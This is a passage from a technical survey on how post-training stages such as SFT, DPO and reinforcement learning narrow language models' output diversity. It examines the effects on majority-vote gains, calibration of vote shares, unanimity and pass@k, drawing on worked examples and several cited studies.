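The better response overtakes the common one when β falls below this value. This happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. A weak penalty can therefore improve answers and make them less varied at the same time. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the formula for the optimum, but under common settings the answers still concentrate.

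GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The theory doesn't explain the runs that settled on 2, since the optimum preserves the starting odds. Chance differences early in training, reinforced by later updates, are a likely explanation.

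Most questions put to a vote have only one right answer, so collapse among equally correct responses mainly reduces the variety of reasoning. Vote share depends on the odds between different answers, and those odds become misleading when training pushes them in the same direction whether the leading answer is right or wrong.

### Four groups of questions

A simplified example shows how such a push affects calibration, discrimination and voting gain. It has four equally large groups of questions that each have two possible answers. The base model's vote shares in the groups are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and its plurality answers are right at exactly those rates, so the vote share is perfectly calibrated. The answer probabilities are then raised to the fourth power and rescaled to sum to 1, which corresponds to an α three times as large as β in the typicality formula. In the 0.6 group, the new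 share is 0.6^4 ÷ (0.6^4 + 0.4^4) = 0.835.

| Base vote share | Accuracy of the plurality answer | Vote share after tuning | 16 of 16 samples agree, base | 16 of 16 samples agree, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.835 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.3% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.996 | 3% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9998 | 19% | 100% |

Raising the answer probabilities to a power above one never changes which answer is most probable, so plurality accuracy stays at 0.75. The mean vote share rises from 0.75 to 0.95, and the expected calibration error rises from zero to 0.20.

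Training does make single answers more accurate. In the 0.6 group, a base sample is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, because it can match a correct plurality answer or differ from a wrong one. Averaged over the groups, single-sample accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.74. A developer who measures only single-sample accuracy would see this nine-point improvement and miss that the vote is no more accurate than before. The gain from voting falls from 10 points to about 1, because single samples now nearly always give the answer that would have won the vote.

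With unlimited samples, the four vote shares would keep their order, and the AUROC would be 0.67 both before and after tuning. With 16 samples, tuning lowers the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.61 because it creates more ties. Questions in the groups with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 almost always get unanimous votes after tuning, and so do more than half of those in the 0.7 group. The drop is moderate because 16 votes still identify many questions in the 0.6 group.

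Tuning also makes unanimous answers more common and less reliable. The base model's samples all agree on about 5% of the questions, and 88% of those answers are right. After tuning, they all agree on 65% of the questions, and 81% of those answers are right. A rule that accepts only unanimous answers would now accept answers to twelve times as many questions, but its error rate would rise from 12% to 19%.

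### Where the example is too simple

Some evidence suggests that raising a base model's distribution over whole responses to a power is a reasonable first approximation of the effect of reinforcement learning. The method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) samples from such a distribution without further training. On single attempts at reasoning problems, it performed about as well as a leading form of reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

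But that power applies to whole responses, whereas the four-group example applies it to answers. Suppose one chain of thought with probability 0.3 leads to answer A, and 14 different chains with probability 0.05 each lead to B. B then leads by 0.7 to 0.3. Squaring the response probabilities gives A 0.09 and B 14 × 0.0025 = 0.035, so after rescaling A leads with a share of 0.72. Sharpening can change the outcome of a vote, for better or worse, if many different chains support one answer and a single common chain supports the other. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) also reports that modest fine-tuning towards the power distribution increased pass@k. Sharpening two answer probabilities, as in the example, could not do that on questions where the right answer trails.

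RLVR also uses correct answers, which raising probabilities to a fixed power does not. On a training question, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A correct answer that starts at 20% would finish above 99.9%, overtaking any wrong answer that had been more common. Vote share and accuracy therefore rise together on questions the model learns to solve through RLVR. On new questions, the outcome depends on whether the model has learned to recognize when its usual answer fails.

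Fan simulated both possibilities with small models that chose among five answers. When no feature of a question revealed whether the usual answer was wrong, GRPO raised single-sample accuracy from 49% to 64%. The accuracy of the most probable answer stayed at 64%, as in the four-group example, and pass@16 fell from 82% to 64.5%. When such features existed and were easy to learn, the most probable answer's accuracy rose from 64% to 82%, and the right answer took the lead on 70% of the questions where it had trailed. That share fell to 56% when the model learned the features ten times more slowly than it sharpened, because sharpening had already removed many correct answers before the model could learn from them.

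Large models may fall anywhere between these cases, and Fan leaves the question to future training runs. Fan's one detailed run on a real model applied 150 steps of GRPO to an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the result was close to pure sharpening. At a temperature of 0.6, single-sample accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 51.5% to 55.7%. The accuracy of a 16-sample vote fell from 68.0% to 66.8%, a difference of only six problems, so the gain from voting over a single sample fell from 16.5 points to 11.1. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) reports longer runs in which the vote's accuracy peaked and then declined while single-sample accuracy improved overall.

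## How much variety each tuning stage removes

Theory predicts that preference and reward training will make a model's samples more alike, but not how much variety each stage of a real training run removes. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement by comparing RLHF with SFT. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their responses were less varied, both to the same prompt and across different prompts.

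That comparison does not show how much variety SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each step of a tuning pipeline separately. SFT and reward training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of complete responses, so how much variety SFT removed depends partly on which kind one measures.

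### Wording, solution path and final answer

Suppose that 16 responses to the prime-number question are all worded differently, and that some add the primes in order while others first pair them into round numbers (3 + 17, 7 + 13, 11 + 19). If they all end in 77, the vote share is still 1. If the 16 responses are instead identical except for the last number, the vote may be split even though the text hardly varies.

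A vote counts only final answers, so variety of wording has no effect on it. Variety of solution method matters indirectly, because different methods tend to produce different wrong answers, which splits the wrong votes and makes it easier for the right answer to win.

Researchers measure the variety of final answers by counting the distinct ones or by computing their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the fraction of samples that give each answer. The entropy is zero if all the samples agree and 0.70 for the earlier split of twelve, three and one. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) both compute answer entropy alongside token-level entropy, which is the model's average uncertainty about the next token. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) notes that the two can diverge under RLVR. Token-level entropy can be high at many points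 because the next step could be phrased in several ways, even though every continuation leads to the same answer.

Measures of text variety are more common because they also work for stories and summaries, which have no final answer, but they are harder to relate to a vote.

### Losses across the Olmo 3 stages

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured the loss of variety at each stage in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using the 13 Olmo 3 versions described earlier. They drew 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks covered summarization, programming, mathematics and other reasoning, instruction following, story writing, and open-ended questions, some about contested values. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only the visible responses.

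For their main measure, they used the embedding model SBERT to turn each response into a vector, then took the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors. This distance is 0 for identical responses and close to 1 for unrelated ones. The table shows how much each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
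|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model | | | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score, which converts the same vectors into an effective number of distinct responses, fell from about 3.4 out of 16 to about 1.8. Temperature explains little of the drop, since lowering the base model's temperature from its recommended 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the distance by only 11%.

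These averages combine tasks with very different results. On GSM8K, the Instruct line lost 39% of the base model's variety at SFT, regained 21% at DPO and lost another 37% in reinforcement learning. Variety in wording and variety in content sometimes changed in opposite directions. In story writing, the finished Think model used more varied language than the base model but told more similar stories. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the SBERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

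Similar text can also contain opposing claims. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the Think model's SBERT distance fell by 78%, but a classifier that compares the responses' logical content found slightly more contradiction than agreement. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing different viewpoints or was simply inconsistent. A large fall in text variety therefore doesn't imply an equally large rise in vote share.

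The 93% figure for reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model is high partly because these runs changed the model so little. On GSM8K, their single-answer accuracy was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The runs used no KL penalty, and the theoretical optimum without one is complete collapse, but they preserved variety because they stopped far from any optimum.

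That can't be the whole explanation, because one longer training run on programming tasks raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, from below 20% to about 66%. The trained model's responses were slightly more varied overall than the base model's, although its correct programs were more alike.

### Why the training data matter

The Think and Instruct lines use the same kinds of training in the same order, but lose variety at different stages. After SFT, the Think model has 38% of the base model's variety and the Instruct model has 62%. The contrast is greater than the difference between those figures, because Instruct's SFT starts from the Think SFT model and so raises variety from 38% to 62%. The same algorithm reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another.

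Think's SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples come from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. SFT minimizes log loss, which pushes a model to match the spread of its training examples. If two teachers usually solve a kind of problem in the same way, a model that fits their solutions well will usually solve it that way too.

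DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety in Instruct but only 4% in Think, perhaps because the models differed before that stage. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in Think the chosen and rejected responses were both already close to the model's usual output, so the gradients were small and there was little variety left to remove. Instruct still had a range of less common responses that DPO could suppress.

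This comparison is not a controlled test of the SFT data, because Instruct and Think start SFT from different models, and retraining an already narrow model on almost any new material might increase its variety. Their DPO datasets also differ. A cleaner experiment would start both lines from the base model and change only the SFT examples. Both lines ended with similar amounts of variety, so the data may have affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost in total.

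*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) provides separate evidence that SFT's effects depend on its data. SFT could generalize better than reinforcement learning when it used a carefully mixed dataset and the same number of generated samples. The improvement came with better coverage of rarer solution methods.

### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

A model that makes fewer mistakes will give less varied responses for that reason alone. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of variety among correct responses by computing the SBERT distance twice, once for all 16 responses to a question and once for only the correct ones. The second calculation required at least two correct responses.

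On GSM8K, the distance among all responses fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct responses, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. By this comparison, about 70% of the lost variety comes from narrowing among correct responses and the rest from removing errors. The paper's summary figures put the share from narrowing a little lower for mathematics, at 57–64%. That share is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions about format. On the programming tests, it is 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval.

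These percentages are approximate because the models' correct responses come from different questions. The base model's come only from questions it answered correctly at least twice, while a better model's also come from harder ones. The difference in questions is small on GSM8K, where nearly every question has some correct responses, but can be large on HumanEval.

Less variety among correct responses doesn't affect a vote when a question has only one right answer. Removing errors raises vote share and accuracy together. Splitting the lost variety into these two parts doesn't measure whether wrong responses converge on the same wrong answer, which is the change that would make a vote misleading.

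The optimum of the KL-penalized objective preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses, so it doesn't explain why variety among correct responses narrows. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, attribute this narrowing to the small number of samples in each training step. They simulated a model that chooses among 300 responses, including two groups of correct ones that represent different solution methods. Even when the two methods started with equal probability and earned equal reward, chance differences between the samples accumulated and one method became more likely than the other.

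They then varied the starting probabilities, the KL penalty and the number of samples per step. In 832 of 900 runs, at least one method became so rare that a training step would average less than one example of it. Only 2.6% of those methods recovered within the next 200 steps. This supports the earlier suggestion that chance explains why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs converged on the answer that started out less likely.

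### What lost variety costs a vote

On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, a gain of 24 points. The finished Think model gained only 0.4 points, from 93.0% to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues describe the single-answer baseline as greedy decoding in one place and as the first of the 16 answers in another. Measured against the base model's average accuracy over all 16 samples, which was 52%, its gain from voting would be about 28 points.

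At least 20 of the 24 points between the two gains reflect Think's high starting accuracy. A vote can't choose an answer that none of the samples contains, and for every model, the samples included a correct answer on at most 97% of the questions. Even a perfect choice among them would therefore have raised Think's accuracy by no more than 4 points. The paper instead attributes Think's small gain to its lack of variety, since 16 nearly identical correct answers add no independent information, but a vote has nothing to improve when all 16 answers are correct.

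Voting raised both models' accuracy by roughly four points on geometry problems from the MATH dataset, even though Think's text was much less varied. The base model rose from 20.5% to 24.6%, and Think rose from about 51% to 55% on this harder test, which gives it more room to improve.

On CRUXEval, which asks for the output of a short program, the base, Think and Instruct models had similar accuracy before voting, with 16%, 16% and 18% of their first answers correct. Voting added 20, 14 and 3 points respectively. Instruct's samples included a correct answer on 76% of the questions, compared with 61% for the base model, but the correct answer rarely won the vote. Measured against the average accuracy of all 16 samples instead, the gains were 16, 17 and −2 points. The evidence that tuning reduced the gain from voting is therefore solid for Instruct but not for Think.

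On MATH algebra problems, two versions had single-answer accuracy of about 49%, but voting added 15 points for the one trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model and only 7 for Think with its written reasoning suppressed. Karouzos and colleagues note that the first model's correct responses were twice as varied, but the variety of its wrong answers is a more likely cause of its larger gain.

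On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. The base model fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, Think from 8.6% to 6.9% and Instruct from 8.1% to 8.0%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that losing variety makes the error worse when a model's most common answer is wrong. That may happen on individual questions, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern, since the base model lost more accuracy than Instruct. The base model's drop fits the earlier expectation that even base models would favour misconceptions that are common in their training text.

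### Agreement on wrong answers

A vote counts final answers, so studies that group responses by final answer come closer to measuring the variety that affects it. A related measure is how often all the samples give the same answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the entropy of the final answers in 256 responses per question from two Qwen2.5 models, before and after RLVR. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the starting models almost never answered correctly. On the harder questions, the trained models often concentrated on wrong answers.

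*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked how many distinct final answers a model gave during training. Reinforcement learning reduced this number even on questions the model had never answered correctly. Since no response to those questions had earned a reward, the researchers concluded that the loss of variety had spread from questions the model had already solved.

This pattern makes agreement misleading because vote share also rises on questions the model can't solve, where the leading answer is usually wrong.

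### The dispute over pass@k

Fewer distinct answers could also mean that a model stops producing some correct answers. Pass@k with a large k tests for this. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by RLVR. On mathematics tests, the trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

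With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the responses to the hardest GSM8K questions, which a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 of these questions at least once and wrote at least one valid chain of thought for 24. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent but doesn't add new ones, while training on a stronger model's solutions can.

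A lower pass@256 has little direct effect on a vote, because answers that rare almost never win. Losing them matters more when a system checks every answer, or when later training could have made them common.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) explains why rare correct answers can disappear even though training rewards them. If RLVR samples eight responses per question, an answer with a 1% probability is missing from 92.3% of these groups. When all eight responses are wrong, GRPO's reward relative to the group average is zero for each of them. The question then provides no signal in favour of the correct answer, while updates from other questions continue to make the model's output more uniform. The correct answer's probability may fall close to zero before it is ever sampled.

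The losses should then be largest on questions that a base model rarely answers correctly but can usually solve within a few hundred attempts. Zhou found this pattern when training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Zhou also tried keeping the model close to its starting distribution on questions where all eight base-model samples were wrong. This preserved more of the rare correct answers than ordinary GRPO and gave better single-attempt accuracy.

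Later results show that pass@k doesn't always fall. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* argues that the range of problems a model can solve can shrink in one stage of training and expand in another. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models and tested each on three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by only 0.5 points, but the effect varied widely. Of the 15 combinations of model and test, pass@256 rose in seven, fell in six and stayed the same in two. It rose on all three tests for Qwen3-8B and fell on all three for Llama 3.1.

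A curriculum method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. In each of three rounds, it took 256 samples per question to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. It trained the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, then used GRPO on questions chosen for their difficulty. Across the five models, 226 of the 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts became solvable, while 38 that had been solvable no longer were.

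Because of the worked solutions, this gain didn't come from reinforcement learning alone, which fits Yue and colleagues' view that new solutions can come from a teacher. At least three of the five starting models had already been through post-training, so the results aren't a direct comparison with base models. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which normally does well on competition mathematics, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish a response in the expected format and length.

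## Base and tuned versions of one model compared as sources of confidence

The earliest comparisons of base and tuned models used the probabilities of single tokens. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that base models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer, and that RLHF harmed this calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described similar harm in GPT-4. Later studies of vote share found that, on questions models answer directly, a base model's share is usually close to its accuracy while a tuned model's is often too high, so the base model is the more trustworthy source of confidence. The main exception is mathematics problems that models reason through before answering, where base models' shares are much too low.

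### Evidence from token probabilities

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with an open model, Llama 2 70B. The chat version's token probabilities were generally worse calibrated than the base version's. They also scored worse on selective answering, measured by averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers as more of the least confident ones are withheld. The chat version had gone through SFT as well as RLHF, so the difference reflects post-training as a whole.

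Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They ran each tuned model both with its chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and with the plain prompt they gave the base model. This let them separate the effect of training from that of the chat format.

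Averaged over the six pairs, accuracy was 68.1% for the base models, 71.8% for the tuned models with the plain prompt and 72.9% with the chat template. Calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with tuning and to 0.22 when the chat template was added, so tuning accounted for most of the increase. The extreme case was the smallest Gemma model, whose error rose from 0.06 to 0.42 with tuning and the chat template, at an accuracy of 58%. A model with that accuracy that put all its probability on one letter for every question would have an error of 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, so this model must have been almost certain of nearly every answer, right or wrong. In all six pairs the tuned model was more accurate but had a worse Brier score, which depends on discrimination as well as calibration.

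When a model gives a one-letter answer at a temperature of 1, the letter's vote share approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. These results therefore also apply to votes on multiple-choice questions that a model answers immediately. For other kinds of answer, the two measures can differ widely. If a model replies "Paris" half the time and "The capital of France is Paris" the other half, the first token "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, but the vote share for Paris is 1.

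A chain of thought can create a gap in the other direction, with the token probability above the vote share. If 10 of 16 chains lead to option B and six to option C, the vote share for B is 0.625. But the letter at the end of each chain may have a probability of 0.99, because the reasoning before it has already settled the choice. The token probability measures how firmly the letter follows from one chain, so it can stay high when disagreement between chains lowers the vote share.

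Tian and colleagues also measured vote shares, because many tuned models don't expose token probabilities. They took ten samples per question and grouped the answers by meaning. With vote share as the measure of confidence, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.08 on TriviaQA (trivia questions), 0.22 on SciQ (science exam questions) and 0.45 on TruthfulQA. Asking GPT-4 to state a probability gave lower errors on all three. So vote share isn't always better calibrated than stated confidence, though it was in Lyu and colleagues' reasoning tests. Without matching vote shares from base models, these figures don't show how much of the error comes from tuning.

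### Vote shares in 650 evaluations

In more than 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues compared base and tuned models as sources of confidence. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets were mathematical: GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-level problems. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions, and SimpleQA's were selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. None of the questions listed possible answers, so random guesses would rarely agree.

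Each prompt contained five examples in the required style, and the researchers sampled 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, a variant of ECE that averages over neighbouring vote shares instead of sorting answers into bins, so the result doesn't change suddenly when a share crosses the edge of a bin.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated too, and a base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A small model can know few of the answers and still be calibrated, as long as its samples disagree more on the questions it doesn't know. Earlier studies of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, including one by Kadavath and colleagues, had found that calibration improved with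 size.

Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because their vote shares were too high. This error can be larger on harder questions, where a model is wrong more often. A model that is right 95% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most five points, even if every vote is unanimous, while one that is right 30% of the time can overstate it by up to 70. Among the overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond this limit. A stronger tuned model may therefore look better calibrated on an easy test only because it makes few mistakes, and it could be more overconfident on harder questions.

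They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The last two belong to the open Zephyr family. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since pretraining and SFT both use log loss. The comparison covers only one line of models, but it holds the starting weights fixed and measures vote share directly.

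These experiments measure calibration, but a model can be overconfident and still rank its answers well. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) reported that chat models' token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were badly calibrated but still helped to predict which answers were right. If the same is true of vote shares, tuning does less harm to a user who only needs to sort answers from most to least reliable than to one who reads a share of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

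A base model's vote share describes the base model's answers, which are more often wrong than a tuned model's, so it can't be used directly as confidence in the tuned model's answer. Some methods do use the base model to correct the tuned one.

### When models reason before answering

The weak but nearly always correct pluralities described earlier came from base models reasoning through GSM8K problems. Base models were also underconfident when they reasoned through problems from OpenMathInstruct-2.

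The share of samples that agree on an answer can be much lower than the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a problem takes six steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.92, independently of the others. A single chain is right with probability 0.92^6, or about 0.61. A mistake can occur at any step and take many forms, so the wrong chains end in many different numbers, none of which gets many votes. With 50 samples, the right answer wins almost every time. If all the questions are like this, the average vote share is about 0.61 and the accuracy of the majority vote is close to 100%.

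If tuning raises the success rate per step to 0.99, the probability that a chain is right becomes 0.94, and so does the vote share. The accuracy of the vote barely changes, but the gap between share and accuracy shrinks from 39 points to about six, so in this example tuning makes the vote share a better estimate of accuracy.

The voting gain limits how underconfident a model can be. On any question, the plurality answer has at least as many votes as the right answer. Averaged over a set of questions, the vote share is therefore at least as high as the accuracy of a single answer, and it follows that

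plurality accuracy − average vote share ≤ plurality accuracy − single-answer accuracy.

The left side is the average underconfidence and the right side is the voting gain. In the six-step example both are 39 points, since nearly every plurality answer is right. When tuning removes the voting gain, the average vote share can only match or exceed the accuracy. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model gained about 28 points from voting, so its average share could have been up to about 28 points too low. The finished Think model gained 0.4 points, so its average share could be at most 0.4 points too low but up to seven points too high.

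In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned, but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. This is probably because their remaining mistakes on easy problems were still spread across different answers, while on hard problems they tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

If a system accepts only answers whose share of the samples is above 0.9, it will send many correct answers from an underconfident model for unnecessary checking and accept wrong answers from an overconfident one. A user who can do the extra checks may therefore still be safer with the base model's low shares.

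Lyu and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that reasoning disrupts calibration. On nine reasoning datasets, they compared direct answers with four styles of written reasoning and found that reasoning improved calibration in every model except the smallest LLaMA. However, their main measure was the Brier score, which can improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose a model that answers directly has a vote share of 0.3 on every question and is right 30% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is

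0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

If reasoning raises the share to 0.6 and makes every plurality answer right, the Brier score improves, falling to 0.4² = 0.16, but the calibration error rises from zero to 0.4.

Temperature also matters. Lyu and colleagues sampled at 0.4, where chains resemble each other more than at 1. This raises vote shares, which helps when they would otherwise be too low. The base version of Mistral-7B had a Brier score of 0.183 and the instruction-tuned version 0.216, averaged over all the datasets and prompt styles. So a base model's vote share can be the better forecast on reasoning tasks too, at least at a lower temperature. But this is only one pair of models, and the average doesn't show how much of the difference comes from calibration.

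Lyu and colleagues also tried replacing the vote share with a measure based on the entropy of all the answers, which takes account of how the remaining votes are spread. This improved GPT-3.5's Brier score from 0.221 to 0.205 but worsened that of Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, from 0.151 to 0.175. They suspect that RLHF explains the difference, but they did not have two models that differed only in RLHF.

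### Unanimous votes before and after tuning

Calibration error is an average, so it doesn't show how often all the samples agree. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, counted these cases on TruthfulQA. Liu drew ten responses per question at a temperature of 1, with a limit of 40 tokens in the main tests, and grouped responses into the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. A question counted as unanimous if all ten responses were in one cluster. The table gives the results for the first 200 questions.

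| Model family | Stage | Unanimous questions | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| | Tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B and Zephyr | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu 3 | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The tuned Qwen3 model's samples were unanimous on 57 of the 200 questions, compared with two for its base version, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For Tulu 3, an open family of tuned Llama models, the number of unanimous questions rose by only one. The tuning recipe evidently matters a great deal, although the models also differ in size and pretraining.

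Liu reports that measures of agreement among samples have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on unanimous questions. By the definition of AUROC, this would be true of any model, because all the answers get the same agreement score. The experiment can still establish how many questions are unanimous.

Agreement also works poorly on this dataset when the samples aren't unanimous. On the questions where the tuned Qwen3 model produced more than one cluster, the entropy of the clusters had an AUROC of only 0.57. A model's samples may lean towards the same misconception without all agreeing. Deciding whether tuning made this worse would require the base model's AUROC on the same questions.

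The share of unanimous questions depends heavily on how one groups the responses. The next table shows this for the tuned Qwen3-14B.

| How responses are grouped | Questions | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Each response logically implies the other, as judged by a separate model | 200 | 6–9% |
| Shared pairs of adjacent characters | 200 | 28.5% |
| Shared pairs of adjacent characters | 790 | 40% |
| Similar embedding vectors | 790 | 79% |

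Liu prefers the character method because it is simple and gives a lower figure than embeddings. Liu thinks the rise from 40% to 79% reveals agreement, since embeddings can recognize the same answer in different words. But embeddings can also place opposing answers close together if both discuss the same subject in similar terms. The logical implication test has the opposite weakness, since it separates matching answers if one contains an extra detail.

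Measured unanimity also varied widely by method for a second model, the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct. It was 1% on 200 questions with the character method, but 78% with one embedding model and 92% with another on 50 questions. Liu takes the agreement between the two high figures as confirmation. However, the two embedding models' cluster counts for each question had a correlation of only 0.03, so they hardly agreed about which questions had varied responses, which is what a user needs to know when deciding whether to trust a particular vote.

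Response length also has a large effect. When Liu raised the limit from 40 to 200 tokens, the tuned Qwen3 model's rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 8%. The base model's rate stayed near zero at every length. Longer responses leave more room for differences in wording, even when their conclusions match.

One of Liu's checks is hard to interpret. Requiring more overlap before two responses can join a cluster should make unanimity rarer, but the reported rate rises from 28% at a threshold of 0.3 to 55% at 0.5. The temperature results are easier to accept. With five samples on each of 50 questions, the unanimity rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

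The base models' figures need the same caution. If each cluster were a different answer, an average of more than nine clusters among ten responses would mean a vote share of 0.1 or 0.2 on most questions. But a base model is unlikely to give nine different answers to "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?", one of the questions in the set, so much of the variety must be in the wording. All of Liu's comparisons between training stages use the character method, so there is no base-model figure to compare with the 79%. The increase in Qwen3 is good evidence that tuning made responses more alike, but it doesn't precisely measure how much more often the answers agree.

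### Which stage does the damage

Liu attributes the rise in agreement among samples largely to DPO rather than SFT. For the Zephyr models, this conclusion relies on the number of questions on which all samples agreed, which was three after SFT and eight after DPO. The average number of clusters, which uses all 200 questions, fell almost equally at the two stages, by 0.65 during SFT and 0.62 during DPO. In Tulu 3, the average fell during SFT, then recovered most of that loss during DPO and RLVR.

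A separate measurement supports Liu's view better. In the Zephyr line, average uncertainty about the next token fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) during SFT, and then to 0.776 during DPO, a drop more than twice as large. But token-level uncertainty and agreement among final answers can change independently, so this doesn't settle which stage affects a vote more.

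Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, had reached the opposite conclusion, that SFT worsened calibration and RLHF did little further harm. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one of two instruction datasets: Alpaca, whose examples an OpenAI model generated from a small set of starting tasks, or OpenAssistant, whose examples volunteers wrote. They then measured the calibration of token probabilities on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU.

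SFT generally made calibration worse, and more so after a second or third pass over the data. Training on Alpaca hurt calibration more than training on OpenAssistant, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to Alpaca's more uniform examples. On MMLU, the first pass over OpenAssistant improved calibration, but later passes reversed the improvement. Training only a LoRA adapter greatly reduced the harm.

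This pattern looks like overfitting, a known risk of SFT on small datasets. Zhu and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with the theory that SFT can preserve calibration, but they show that it can fail to under common training conditions.

Their evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration is weaker. They started RLHF from a model already trained on Alpaca for three passes, so its calibration had already suffered. They also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which had limited the harm during SFT. Calibration got no worse over three passes of RLHF, but heavier preference training, or training from a better-calibrated model, could have had a different effect.

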